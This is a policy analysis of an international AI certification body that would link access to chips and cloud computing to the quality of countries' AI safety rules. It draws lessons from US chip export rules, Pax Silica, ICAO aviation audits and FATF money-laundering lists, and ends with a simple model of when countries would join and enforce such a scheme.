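A government in the capped group could roughly double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on security and technology. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, didn't count towards the cap. The rule also let approved cloud companies from the United States or allied countries build data centres in capped countries without using up those countries' allowances, but each company could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one capped country. Exporters would also have needed licences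 to send the weights of the most capable unpublished models abroad.

The rule grouped countries more by their relations with Washington and the risk of chips reaching China than by the quality of their AI regulation. The EU's AI Act applies in both Poland and Germany, so an IAIO auditor would have had little reason to treat them differently, but the rule capped chip exports to Poland and not to Germany.

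The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended countries in the middle group. Nobody therefore knows whether the caps would have worked. The reversal showed how easily one government can undo such a policy, and a certification scheme that relied on US export law would run the same risk after every American election.

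The following table compares the schemes.

| Scheme | Who decides | What suppliers withhold | How a country restores supply | Could China join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO | The IAIO certifies; each exporting state decides on sales | AI inputs, models and products | Regains its certificate and meets the exporter's other conditions | Yes, but the US could still refuse it chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | International AI Agency | State-of-the-art chips | Gets its frontier AI rules certified | In principle |
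| Chips for Peace | Member states, through a central organisation | Chips, chipmaking tools, large-scale cloud computing, risky model weights | Presumably complies and rejoins | O'Keefe leaves this open |
| 2025 draft agreement | Executive Council led by the US and China | Chips and chipmaking inputs | Joins and accepts monitoring | Yes, as a leader |
| AI Diffusion Rule | US government | Chips and some model weights | Negotiates with Washington | No |

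### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, is the nearest thing to a suppliers' club in late 2026. It began with a declaration in December 2025. Seven countries signed at the launch, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF, an American think tank. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as a reversal of the Diffusion Rule because it aims to give trusted partners access to American AI technology, and noted in March that it had no licensing requirements.

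A smaller group signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. The ten signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026; Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

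The signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure they need to protect. The technologies include software, materials and manufacturing know-how, and the infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories promised to work together to protect both, and called for stronger enforcement of national policies that keep sensitive technology from those who should not have it. Five proposed working groups would deal with innovation policy, the use of AI in industry, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

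The declaration does not oblige signatories to refuse a sale. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it imposes no immediate trade restrictions, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) says that it leaves implementation open. The published accounts describe no certifying body, no audit of a country's AI rules and no procedure for cutting off a country that falls short. The declaration is meant to protect the signatories' own technology and supplies, whereas the IAIO would use access to chips and cloud computing to get other countries to improve their safety rules.

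A related American project could eventually help exporters track their chips. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for a system that would verify cargo cryptographically and use AI to judge which shipments were risky. The system would start in Panama, and the department proposed to spend up to $50 million on it. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

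The declaration doesn't name China, but Chinese state media took it as an attempt to exclude the country. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and accuses them of blockading the AI supply chain. A certifying body that grew out of Pax Silica would have to overcome that suspicion before China let it audit anything.

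It would also need to cover more of the supply chain. The ten signatories include the countries that lead in chip design and memory, but neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed in November. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts the Netherlands as a member of the wider alliance and gives Taiwan only guest status. Without those two governments, the signatories would have to rely on the reach of US export law to control ASML's machines and most of TSMC's chips.

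## What have aviation safety audits achieved?

No group of chip suppliers has yet audited a country's AI regulator, so evidence on whether such audits work has to come from other industries. Trager and colleagues draw heavily on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Since 1999 it has also audited how well governments enforce them.

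### How ICAO audits a country

ICAO's auditors examine a government's system for overseeing aviation safety, rather than inspecting airlines. They cover eight areas: aviation law, the organisation of the regulator, staff licensing and training, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and airports. They use a standard list of questions, which had 790 questions in the edition that applied from 2022 to 2024.

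Some questions ask whether a country has set up what it needs, such as a law or a team of trained inspectors. Others ask whether the regulator checks airlines before licensing them, inspects them afterwards and makes them fix problems. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. Each unsatisfactory answer produces a finding, which stays open until ICAO has verified that the country fixed the problem.

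Anyone can look up a country's scores in ICAO's online viewer, *USOAP Results*. The details are less public. As of 2008, each state could choose to post either its full report or a one-page chart, although officials from other states could read the full report on a secure site (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008).

The most serious audit finding is a "significant safety concern". ICAO defines this as a state allowing an airline or other holder of an authorisation to keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO sends the details to every member government and puts a red flag on its public website if the state doesn't fix the problem quickly. At the end of 2024, nine concerns were open in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe, according to ICAO (2025).

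The United States and China both hosted ICAO audits in 2024, so neither objects in principle to international auditors examining a national regulator. But ICAO carried out only 36 full audits in the three years to 2024, and at that pace it would need 16 years to audit every member. Governments postponed ten audits and other activities during those three years. ICAO's manual now allows it to respond to requests to postpone by formally demanding information and, if necessary, issuing a significant safety concern. An AI auditor would have to return much more often, since a country's developers could release many generations of models in 16 years.

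### Who closes the airspace?

An ICAO warning does not ground any aircraft. In September 2026 journalists asked the head of Russia's aviation agency whether ICAO could close Russian airspace. "They can only recommend," he replied, according to Vesti.az's *Росавиация* (2026). In 2022 an ICAO spokesman told reporters that red flags inform other countries and that each state decides how to use them, Airways reported.

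National authorities impose the restrictions. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and puts each country in Category 1 or Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can't start or expand flights to the United States, including through a code-share, in which one airline sells seats on another's flight under its own flight number.

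The European Commission keeps an Air Safety List, through which it can ban single airlines or every airline that a country's regulator oversees. On 9 June 2026, 154 airlines were under a complete ban, down from 169 a year earlier. Passport News' *Partially Closed Skies* (2026) attributes most of the fall to repairs and the lifting of bans on whole countries. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum.

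The IAIO proposal divides the work the same way. But the FAA makes its own assessments, so a country can satisfy ICAO and still face American restrictions, as Thailand did for more than seven years.

### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO's auditors inspected Thailand's Department of Civil Aviation in January 2015. The department reportedly satisfied only 21 of 100 criteria, and Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* lists the licensing and training of personnel among the weak areas. Japan and South Korea reacted in March by stopping Thai airlines from adding flights, before ICAO publicly red-flagged Thailand in June.

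The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December. Shepardson (2025), in *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*, attributes this to a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods. The European Commission reviewed Thai airlines the same month and banned none.

By then Thailand had replaced the department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), which brought in the consulting arm of Britain's aviation authority and began to recertify the country's airlines. ICAO removed the red flag in October 2017.

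The American restriction lasted much longer. The FAA began a reassessment in November 2024 and produced 36 findings, which CAAT addressed by revising its regulations and working with the industry. After a final review from 10 to 12 March 2025, the FAA restored Thailand's Category 1 rating on 22 April.

Thailand is a good case for the certification model. Within months of a bad audit, it faced foreign restrictions, and the government rebuilt its regulator. Thailand had a large tourist industry to protect, and it could fix the faults by hiring inspectors and rewriting rules, without giving up anything it valued.

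The Asian restrictions probably mattered more than the American one. Thai Airways had ended its last US route in October 2015, before the downgrade, and no airline was flying between the two countries when Thailand regained its Category 1 rating (ch-aviation, *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1*, 2025). A Category 2 rating restricts the foreign country's airlines, so United Airlines could have flown to Bangkok throughout the downgrade, although CAAT (2025) presents United's return on 26 October 2025 as a sign of renewed confidence.

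### Russia from 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, and sanctions forced leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. Irish companies owned 515 aircraft in the Russian fleet, worth about $10 billion and registered in Bermuda and Ireland. In early March, Bermuda began suspending their certificates of airworthiness, which confirm that an aircraft is fit to fly.

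Russia kept the aircraft. A decree of 19 March allowed airlines to register them in Russia without proof that they had been removed from the foreign register, although under the Chicago Convention an aircraft "cannot be validly registered in more than one State". ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) quotes the transport minister as saying that almost 800 aircraft had already moved to the Russian register and that returning them would leave Russia "without aviation".

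On 28 March ICAO asked Russia how it made sure that aircraft had left their old registers. Russia supplied no evidence, and on 15 June ICAO notified all member states of a significant safety concern. A week later ICAO's governing Council called on Russia to stop. Russia held a seat on the Council but had no veto, and the decision needed only a majority. ICAO published the safety concern in September. At the Assembly that autumn, member states condemned the violations and voted Russia off the Council.

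ICAO issued a formal warning to a permanent member of the Security Council less than three months after the decree. But the warning carried no penalty, and the toughest restrictions were already in place. In April, the EU had added 21 Russian airlines to its Air Safety List and the FAA had moved Russia to Category 2.

Countries friendlier to Russia responded in different ways. China barred double-registered aircraft from its airspace, according to AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners*. Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Sri Lanka continued to accept some of the aircraft. On 6 June an Aeroflot plane flew from Colombo to Moscow, three months after Bermuda suspended the plane's certificate.

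ICAO's safety warning about Russia was still in place in September 2025, when Russia asked the Assembly to rescind its condemnation. The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) calls the warning political and objects that ICAO issued it without an on-site audit. Russia cites its score of 80.69 per cent in the last full audit, in 2014 and 2015, and its average of 1.6 accidents per million departures between 2020 and 2024, compared with 2.0 for ICAO members.

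Russia can't rebut the charge with these numbers. Auditors didn't need to visit Russia to learn of a policy that its government had published, and an accident rate that includes the two years before the decree can't show that the decree was harmless. Russia has a better argument that the flag is too broad. The flag covers the whole field of airworthiness, although thousands of Russian aircraft have only one registration, and the public notice doesn't explain this.

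Russia did compromise with some owners. From 2023, Russian insurers paid leasing companies for part of the fleet, which allowed those aircraft to be transferred lawfully.

Russian airlines have kept flying domestically, but with growing difficulty. Western sanctions cut off both new aircraft and spare parts. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reports that Russia was looking for planes in Vietnam in October 2026. A month later, Euronews' *Russia plans ticket fee to bankroll struggling aircraft industry* (2026) described a planned ticket fee to help fund domestic aircraft production.

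Thailand gained a better regulator and access to more markets by complying. Russia would have had to hand back much of its fleet, and Western airspace would have stayed closed to it because of the war. A government has little reason to comply in return for a certificate if its trading partners would still exclude it for other reasons. China could be in that position under the IAIO's export rule.

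### Do the audits make flying safer?

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* compares audit scores for 159 states and finds that the average rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent in 2024, though the gains were uneven.

| What the auditors examine | Average score, 2014 (%) | Average score, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
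| Regulator and its functions | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Scores rose by an average of 9.6 points in the first five rows, which cover what a state sets up, such as laws and staff. They rose by an average of only 3.7 points in the last three, which cover what the state does with those laws and staff. Governments made the least progress at getting known problems fixed. An AI auditor should expect the same pattern, with new laws and agencies appearing faster than enforcement.

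ICAO also compares each audit with the country's previous one. Over ten years, 50 audits produced a higher score and 39 a lower one, for an average gain of 4.94 points, which ICAO takes as evidence that its programme works. In 2022 to 2024 alone, however, 25 scores rose by an average of 11.16 points and 17 fell by an average of 16.98, which works out to an average loss of 0.2 points. ICAO chooses countries partly by risk, so the countries it audited may not be typical in either period.

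According to ICAO, after the audits began, the number of fatal accidents fell well below what it would have been if the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. But ICAO gives part of the credit to better technology and other safety measures, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the audits.

It would be difficult to separate the effect of audits from other causes of safety improvements. ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members by the end of 2024, which leaves almost no unaudited countries for comparison. Researchers could instead use the timing of first audits, or compare countries that the FAA downgraded with similar ones that it didn't. But fatal accidents are so rare that many countries go years without one, so either method would have little data. A downgrade may also follow an unusually bad spell, after which the accident record would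 probably improve anyway.

Trager and colleagues write that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a many-thousandfold increase in passengers, and treat this as a success of the ICAO regime. The fall in risk per passenger is enormous, but little of it can be due to audits, which began 55 years into the period. The starting point is also a wartime year, and governments signed the Chicago Convention only that December. Over the following decades, airlines adopted jet engines, weather radar, flight simulators and systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain and other aircraft.

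ICAO's standards may have helped to spread some of these improvements, but two totals 75 years apart can't show how much they helped. Trager and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in their paper, where they credit much of aviation's safety to national regulators, airlines and airports working together. The rise in accidents in the late 1980s and 1990s does favour audits over standards alone, because the standards were long established by then but nobody audited whether every state enforced them. That rise led ICAO to start the audit programme.

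### From aircraft and ships to AI models

Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization, another UN agency, audits its members but can't punish them. Trager and colleagues describe how port authorities can refuse entry to ships from a country that breaks its standards, or detain them, and how ships that have called at a non-compliant port risk costly inspections and delays. Port inspectors can also board a ship and judge its condition directly, so a careful owner whose ship sails under the flag of a lax country has a chance to prove that the ship is safe. The IAIO's import ban would not give a careful AI company that chance.

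Russia's leased fleet shows the limits of controlling physical goods such as chips after delivery. The Irish owners had contracts, valid registrations and the support of ICAO, but the aircraft were in Russia and stayed there. If a country lost its certificate after buying or leasing chips, the company that supplied them would probably do no better at getting them back.

AI models are harder to control than aircraft. An airline cannot serve Paris without landing an aircraft in France, where officials can read its registration, inspect it and ground it. If France bans the airline, people in France are safer from its aircraft even if the airline's home country never improves its regulator. But someone in France can use an AI model over the internet while it runs in an uncertified country, or download a copy, and a French company can build it into a product without telling customers where the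 model came from. Criminals abroad could also use the model against people in France without anyone importing it. Customs officers and regulators have to detect a model before they can enforce a ban on uncertified AI.

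## What have the money-laundering lists achieved?

Money, like an AI model, can cross a border without going through customs. Governments control it mainly by making banks check their customers. In 1989 the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set a common standard for these checks. FATF has 40 members, including the European Commission, and works with nine regional bodies. The whole network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to *FATF February 2026 Plenary* (Ibekaku-Nwagwu, 2026).

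No treaty makes FATF's recommendations binding, but most governments have written them into law, partly because they fear being put on its public lists of countries with weak controls. FATF is therefore the closest existing parallel to an IAIO that certifies countries and leaves the penalties to others.

### How a country gets onto a list and off it

In its 40 recommendations, FATF tells governments to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify customers and report suspicious payments, and track who really owns companies. Officials from other countries grade each government's laws and institutions against every recommendation, then visit the country and separately grade the government on 11 practical outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers and whether courts confiscate criminals' money. FATF added the outcomes in 2013, after many countries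 had passed good laws but done little to enforce them.

In the round of evaluations that followed, FATF considered a country for listing if it met any of these conditions:

- It got one of the two lowest of four grades on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations.
- It got one of those grades on three or more of six key recommendations, which cover basics such as customer checks.
- It got the lowest of four grades on at least six of the 11 outcomes.
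- It got one of the two lowest grades on at least nine outcomes, including the very lowest on two or more.

A member or regional body could also nominate a country that met none of them. The country normally had a year to fix its worst problems. If it didn't, its government agreed an action plan with FATF, and FATF put the country on the grey list.

Bulgaria made its commitment in October 2023. By June 2026 it had "substantially completed" its plan, according to FATF (2026), which was next due to visit and check that the reforms were under way and likely to last. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that FATF took Bulgaria off the list on 30 October, along with Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Côte d'Ivoire had taken two years and Congo four.

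The black list is for countries with more serious faults, and missing a deadline doesn't automatically put a country on it. Cameroon and Haiti had missed every deadline in their plans by June 2026 and were still on the grey list. In October FATF told Vietnam that it would consider "next steps" if the country made no tangible improvements by the next meeting, according to *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA.

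The table shows the lists after the October meeting. Its grey-list entries are the countries in FATF's June *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), except the four that have since left.

| List | Countries | What FATF asks of other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Restrict financial ties, for example by keeping out the country's banks |
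| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Make banks carry out extra checks |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands, Yemen | Take FATF's findings into account when judging risk |

### How a non-binding list becomes costly

Grey-listing harms a country through the way governments and banks respond to the list. FATF itself does not ask anyone to penalise listed countries. It warns against "cutting-off entire classes of customers" and wants humanitarian aid and migrants' remittances to keep flowing.

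European Union law goes further than FATF asks. The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries, and in June 2025 it added ten that had agreed action plans with FATF, including Kenya. Banks in the EU must apply enhanced due diligence to business involving any listed country. A French bank that handles a payment for a Kenyan company must therefore find out more about the company, its owners and the source of the money, and then watch the account more closely. Organisations that manage EU funds also face limits on new operations with entities based in listed countries (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1675*, 2025).

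Britain used to require enhanced checks for countries on either FATF list. Since 30 June 2026 it has required them automatically only for those on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Firms must still make extra checks wherever they find a high risk, but grey-listing now has a smaller automatic effect in Britain than in France. The American regulator only tells banks to consider FATF's position when they review their procedures.

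Banks often do more than the law requires. A small country's bank usually can't make dollar payments itself, so it keeps an account with a large foreign bank, called a correspondent, which makes them for it. The correspondent earns little from the account and risks a huge fine if criminals use it. HSBC, for example, paid US authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures that included handling Mexican drug money. When FATF lists the small country, the correspondent may decide that the extra checks cost more than the account brings in, and close it. Local businesses then struggle to pay foreign suppliers, although no government has sanctioned them.

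### Does money stay away?

The best-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. Using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, they compared capital inflows when a country was on the grey list with inflows when it was not. Many other things affect investment, so they used a machine-learning method to choose which economic and political variables to control for.

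The study found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. For a country with a $100 billion economy, that would mean $7.6 billion less foreign money each year. Separate estimates showed falls of 3.0 per cent of GDP in direct investment, 2.9 per cent in purchases of shares and bonds, and 3.6 per cent in other flows, such as bank loans.

Other researchers found smaller effects or none. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. It found that after grey-listing, the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10 per cent, while the number it sent didn't change. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (2017), by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and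 Donato Masciandaro, found no general fall in international bank flows to listed countries.

These studies measure different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. The number of payments could fall by a tenth and investment could still fall sharply if the missing payments were large. But 7.6 per cent of GDP is a large effect for a list that involves no call for penalties. The estimate may be too high because FATF tends to list countries whose institutions are in trouble, and investors may be leaving for the same reasons. Controlling for measured variables can't fully remove this problem, because a corruption scandal or a loss of confidence in the courts may not show up in the data. Grey-listing probably discourages some foreign money, but its average effect could be well below the IMF paper's figure.

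### Do governments change their laws?

The evidence here is stronger. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that countries listed by FATF made terrorist financing a crime in the way it recommends sooner than unlisted countries did. She argues that banks and investors drive much of this effect, because they treat FATF as a credible judge of risk and move business away from listed countries. She develops the argument in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022).

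The effect of market pressure is hard to separate from the other effects of a listing. A grey-listed government also gets a written plan, deadlines, several reviews a year and often foreign experts to help draft its laws. Some ministers may act because the listing embarrasses them. Morse's explanation fits how banks behave, but a certifying body that copied the list without FATF's close supervision might get less reform.

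Laws have also changed a great deal worldwide. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The lists don't explain the whole rise, since countries that never came close to being listed also changed their laws. They had other reasons to do so, including terrorist attacks, pressure from the United States and the wish to avoid a bad evaluation.

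### Has crime fallen?

Countries scored much lower in the same 2022 report for what they did in practice. Of 120 countries evaluated, 97 per cent got one of the two lowest grades for how well banks and other businesses prevented laundering and terrorist financing. Only 9 per cent did well at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts. ICAO found a smaller gap of this kind in aviation, where governments improved their laws more than their inspections.

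In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies follow international standards, which require them to identify their customers with proper documents. They posed as consultants and emailed over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries more than 7,400 times, asking for companies whose owners would be hard to trace. In nearly half of their replies, the firms didn't ask for the required documents, and in 22 per cent they asked for no identification at all. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure from international lists for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

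That last result is some evidence that outside pressure can change both the law and what businesses do. It doesn't show that criminals laundered less money, since they could have moved their laundering to a laxer country.

Nobody has a reliable measure of whether laundering has fallen. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized well under 1 per cent of it. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), calculated that the anti-laundering system takes less than 0.1 per cent of criminals' income and costs businesses over a hundred times what governments recover. His figures depend on rough estimates of hidden money and leave out any crime that the controls deterred. Even a large error would leave the amount recovered very small.

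### Cosmetic compliance

A government that wants to escape a list has an incentive to do whatever the evaluators count. It can pass a law and open an agency, then neglect both. Critics call this cosmetic compliance. The gap between the legal and practical grades suggests that it is common, although a government that can't afford investigators can produce the same gap in good faith.

FATF's main answer is to test whether a country's measures work in practice. Ibekaku-Nwagwu, a lawyer who chairs the Commonwealth Lawyers Association's anti-corruption committee, writes that modern laws did not protect African countries from grey-listing. FATF has also tightened its follow-up. In its new round of evaluations, each country gets a list of the most important improvements and three years to make them, according to FATF (2026).

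Outcomes are harder to fake than laws, but governments can still work to improve the indicator instead of reducing crime. The action plans for Angola, Bolivia, Kenya and Nepal all call for more money-laundering investigations and prosecutions. Police can meet that demand by opening many small cases without investigating a minister's friends. On the final visit, assessors check that reforms have begun and still have political support, so a country can leave the list long before anyone could tell whether crime has fallen.

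Some countries return to the grey list after leaving it. FATF monitored and released Iraq, Kenya, Nepal and Vietnam in the 2010s, and all four were on the list again in October 2026. This doesn't prove that their earlier reforms were fake, because FATF's first reviews of these countries concentrated on laws, and the later ones added the harder test of results. But removal from the list was a poor guide to how well a country's controls would perform later.

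An IAIO would face the same problem with a country such as Selvia, which could raise its count of inspected data centres by visiting harmless ones. The auditors would need to choose some cases themselves and follow them to the end.

### Poor countries and powerful ones

FATF grey-listed 22 of Africa's 54 states in its last full round of evaluations. Ibekaku-Nwagwu says they stayed on the list for an average of three years, with "grave economic consequences", though she does not estimate the damage. She attributes many of the failures to a lack of money, staff and capable institutions, and wants FATF to find out why a country is struggling and work with it before listing it. By the end of October 2026, only four of the 22 were still listed: Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan.

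FATF changed its listing criteria in October 2024, partly in response to such complaints. In the new round it prioritizes its members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion, double the previous threshold. It will not normally review countries the United Nations classes as least developed unless they pose a significant risk. If FATF reviews such a country, it can allow two years for improvements instead of one. FATF expected these changes to halve the number of least developed countries on its list.

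It is too early to check that forecast. Six of the 18 countries on the October list were in the least developed group, but they were listed under the old rules. The reform should spare some poor countries the cost of listing, and it makes sense if little dirty money passes through them. But launderers could respond by moving their business there. An AI certifying body could face this problem sooner, because a poor country can acquire a dangerous data centre in a year or two if a foreign company builds it.

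FATF has made other concessions. It revised its first recommendation in 2025 to encourage simpler checks where risks are low, so that poor people could open bank accounts more easily. In June 2026 it changed its rules on terrorist sanctions to protect humanitarian aid and gave observer status to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies.

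The complaint that FATF is lenient towards powerful countries is harder to answer. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade for tracking the real owners of companies, yet the country has never been on a list. This was correct under the published criteria, because they count failures across the whole system and the United States did well enough on most other points. A country can therefore avoid being listed despite one very serious failure. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new law meant to improve this tracking.

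Governments have also protected their friends from other lists. In 2019 the European Commission tried to add Saudi Arabia and four US territories to the EU's list of high-risk countries. The Saudi and US governments objected, and EU member states unanimously rejected the list.

Membership and wealth don't always protect a country from being listed. FATF grey-listed two of its own members, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, and the wealthy United Arab Emirates in 2022. All three have since left the grey list. However, no FATF member state was on the grey list or the blacklist in October 2026. Russia is the only permanent member of the Security Council that FATF has listed. It was on an earlier blacklist from 2000 to 2002, before it joined FATF.

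### Why is Russia not on the black list?

In February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia's membership for breaching the organisation's core principles. Suspension shut Russia out of FATF's meetings but put no new duties on foreign banks. Ukraine, which is not a member, had wanted Russia on the black list since April 2022, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia not added to FATF's "blacklist" again* (2024). Ukraine cited Russia's arms trade with North Korea and its growing financial links with Iran, two countries on the list.

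Listing Russia required the consensus of FATF's members, as Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* explains, and they did not reach it. China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa opposed Ukraine's proposal in October 2024, according to Reuters sources cited in RBC-Ukraine's *FATF doesn't add Russia to blacklist, as several countries oppose*. Brazil reportedly opposed it too. Before a meeting in June 2023, the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Ukraine concerned over Russia's blackmailing of FATF members* accused Moscow of pressing its trading partners to oppose any listing "vocally".

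The FATF decides by consensus, so these objections from a handful of governments were enough to protect Russia. A majority vote might have gone the other way, since most FATF members are Western countries or their allies.

The rule may not be the whole explanation. FATF's last full evaluation of Russia, in 2019, was fairly favourable, so Russia's grades did not qualify it for a listing. FATF mostly assesses how well a government stops private criminals, and Ukraine's case was largely about what the Russian state itself was doing. A member could have opposed the listing on those grounds without wanting to help Moscow. But the same members had allowed Russia's suspension. The most likely reason for the difference is that suspension required nothing of Chinese or Indian banks, while blacklisting would have put pressure on them to treat Russia, a major trading partner, the same way as Iran.

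The EU eventually acted alone. On 3 December 2025 the European Commission added Russia to the EU's own list, in a new category for countries that FATF has suspended but not listed. The Commission found that Russia's financial intelligence unit answers directly to the president, that recent reforms had made company ownership harder to trace, and that Russian rules on crypto-assets fell short of FATF's standards. The decision was due to take effect within two months unless the European Parliament or member states blocked it, according to OSW's *Russia added to the EU’s ‘blacklist’ of money-laundering jurisdictions* (2025).

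Miles Kellerman, a governance scholar at Leiden University, expected the EU's listing of Russia to change little at large European banks, which already treated Russian clients as high-risk because of sanctions. He thought it would matter more for lawyers, estate agents and crypto platforms, some of which had accepted dubious clients while Russia was on neither list. European Pravda's *What does adding Russia to EU blacklist mean* (2025) also reports his warning that innocent people, including anti-Putin dissidents in Europe, would face the same extra checks.

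## When does a trade penalty make countries join and comply?

Thailand gave in to aviation restrictions and Russia did not, largely because complying was worth much more to Thailand. A government deciding whether to join an AI agreement would likewise weigh what it would give up by complying against what it would lose by staying out.

### Two conditions

A country has reason to join if

L + B > C

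L is the income a country would lose each year if members restricted their AI trade with it. B is the yearly value of membership benefits, such as technical help. C is the yearly cost of compliance, which includes paying for a regulator and whatever companies lose by following the rules. L is smaller than the value of the affected trade because exporters can sell some of their goods elsewhere.

A member has reason to enforce the restrictions if

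E < P

E is what a member country loses by refusing to trade with uncertified countries, and P is what it would lose if other members punished it for trading with them anyway.

Two invented countries illustrate the first condition. Selvia, from the earlier example, exports much of what it makes. Tarvania is a large economy that makes its own chips and sells most of its AI products at home. It would lose a lot by complying because the rules would slow its frontier developers.

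| Billions of dollars a year | Selvia | Tarvania |
|---|---|---|
| Size of economy | 100 | 20,000 |
| Income lost outside if every other country is a member (L) | 5 | 40 |
| Benefits of membership (B) | 0.5 | 10 |
| Cost of compliance (C) | 2 | 80 |

If every other country were a member, Selvia would gain $5.5 billion a year by joining and pay $2 billion, so it would join. Tarvania would gain $50 billion but pay $80 billion, so it would stay out. Exclusion would cost Tarvania eight times as much as Selvia in dollars, but this would be only 0.2 per cent of Tarvania's income, compared with 5 per cent of Selvia's.

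L depends on who else has joined. Suppose it is proportional to the share of Selvia's affected exports that members buy. When members buy 30 per cent, L is $1.5 billion and Selvia breaks even by joining. If nobody has joined yet, L is zero, and joining would cost Selvia $2 billion for benefits worth $0.5 billion. An agreement therefore needs founders that want the rules even without a penalty, or that together buy enough to make others join.

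These calculations also assume that members will restrict trade. If Selvia thought there was only a 50% chance that they would, it should count only half of L.

### Making enforcement a condition of certification

A member that refuses to trade with an outsider loses money, while all members benefit from the pressure on the outsider. Each member would therefore rather let the others refuse, which economists call free-riding. Suppose Tarvania stays out, and Selvia, a member, would lose $0.5 billion a year by giving up Tarvanian AI products. If members aren't penalized for buying those products, P is zero and Selvia keeps buying. Once enough members do the same, Tarvania loses nothing by staying out, and other countries have less reason to join.

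Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. After some lead time, the IAIO would certify only countries that had written the import and export restrictions into their laws. A member that kept trading with Tarvania would lose its certificate, and with it L and B. If Tarvania buys a fifth of Selvia's affected exports, L is now $4 billion and P is $4.5 billion, which is nine times the cost of enforcement.

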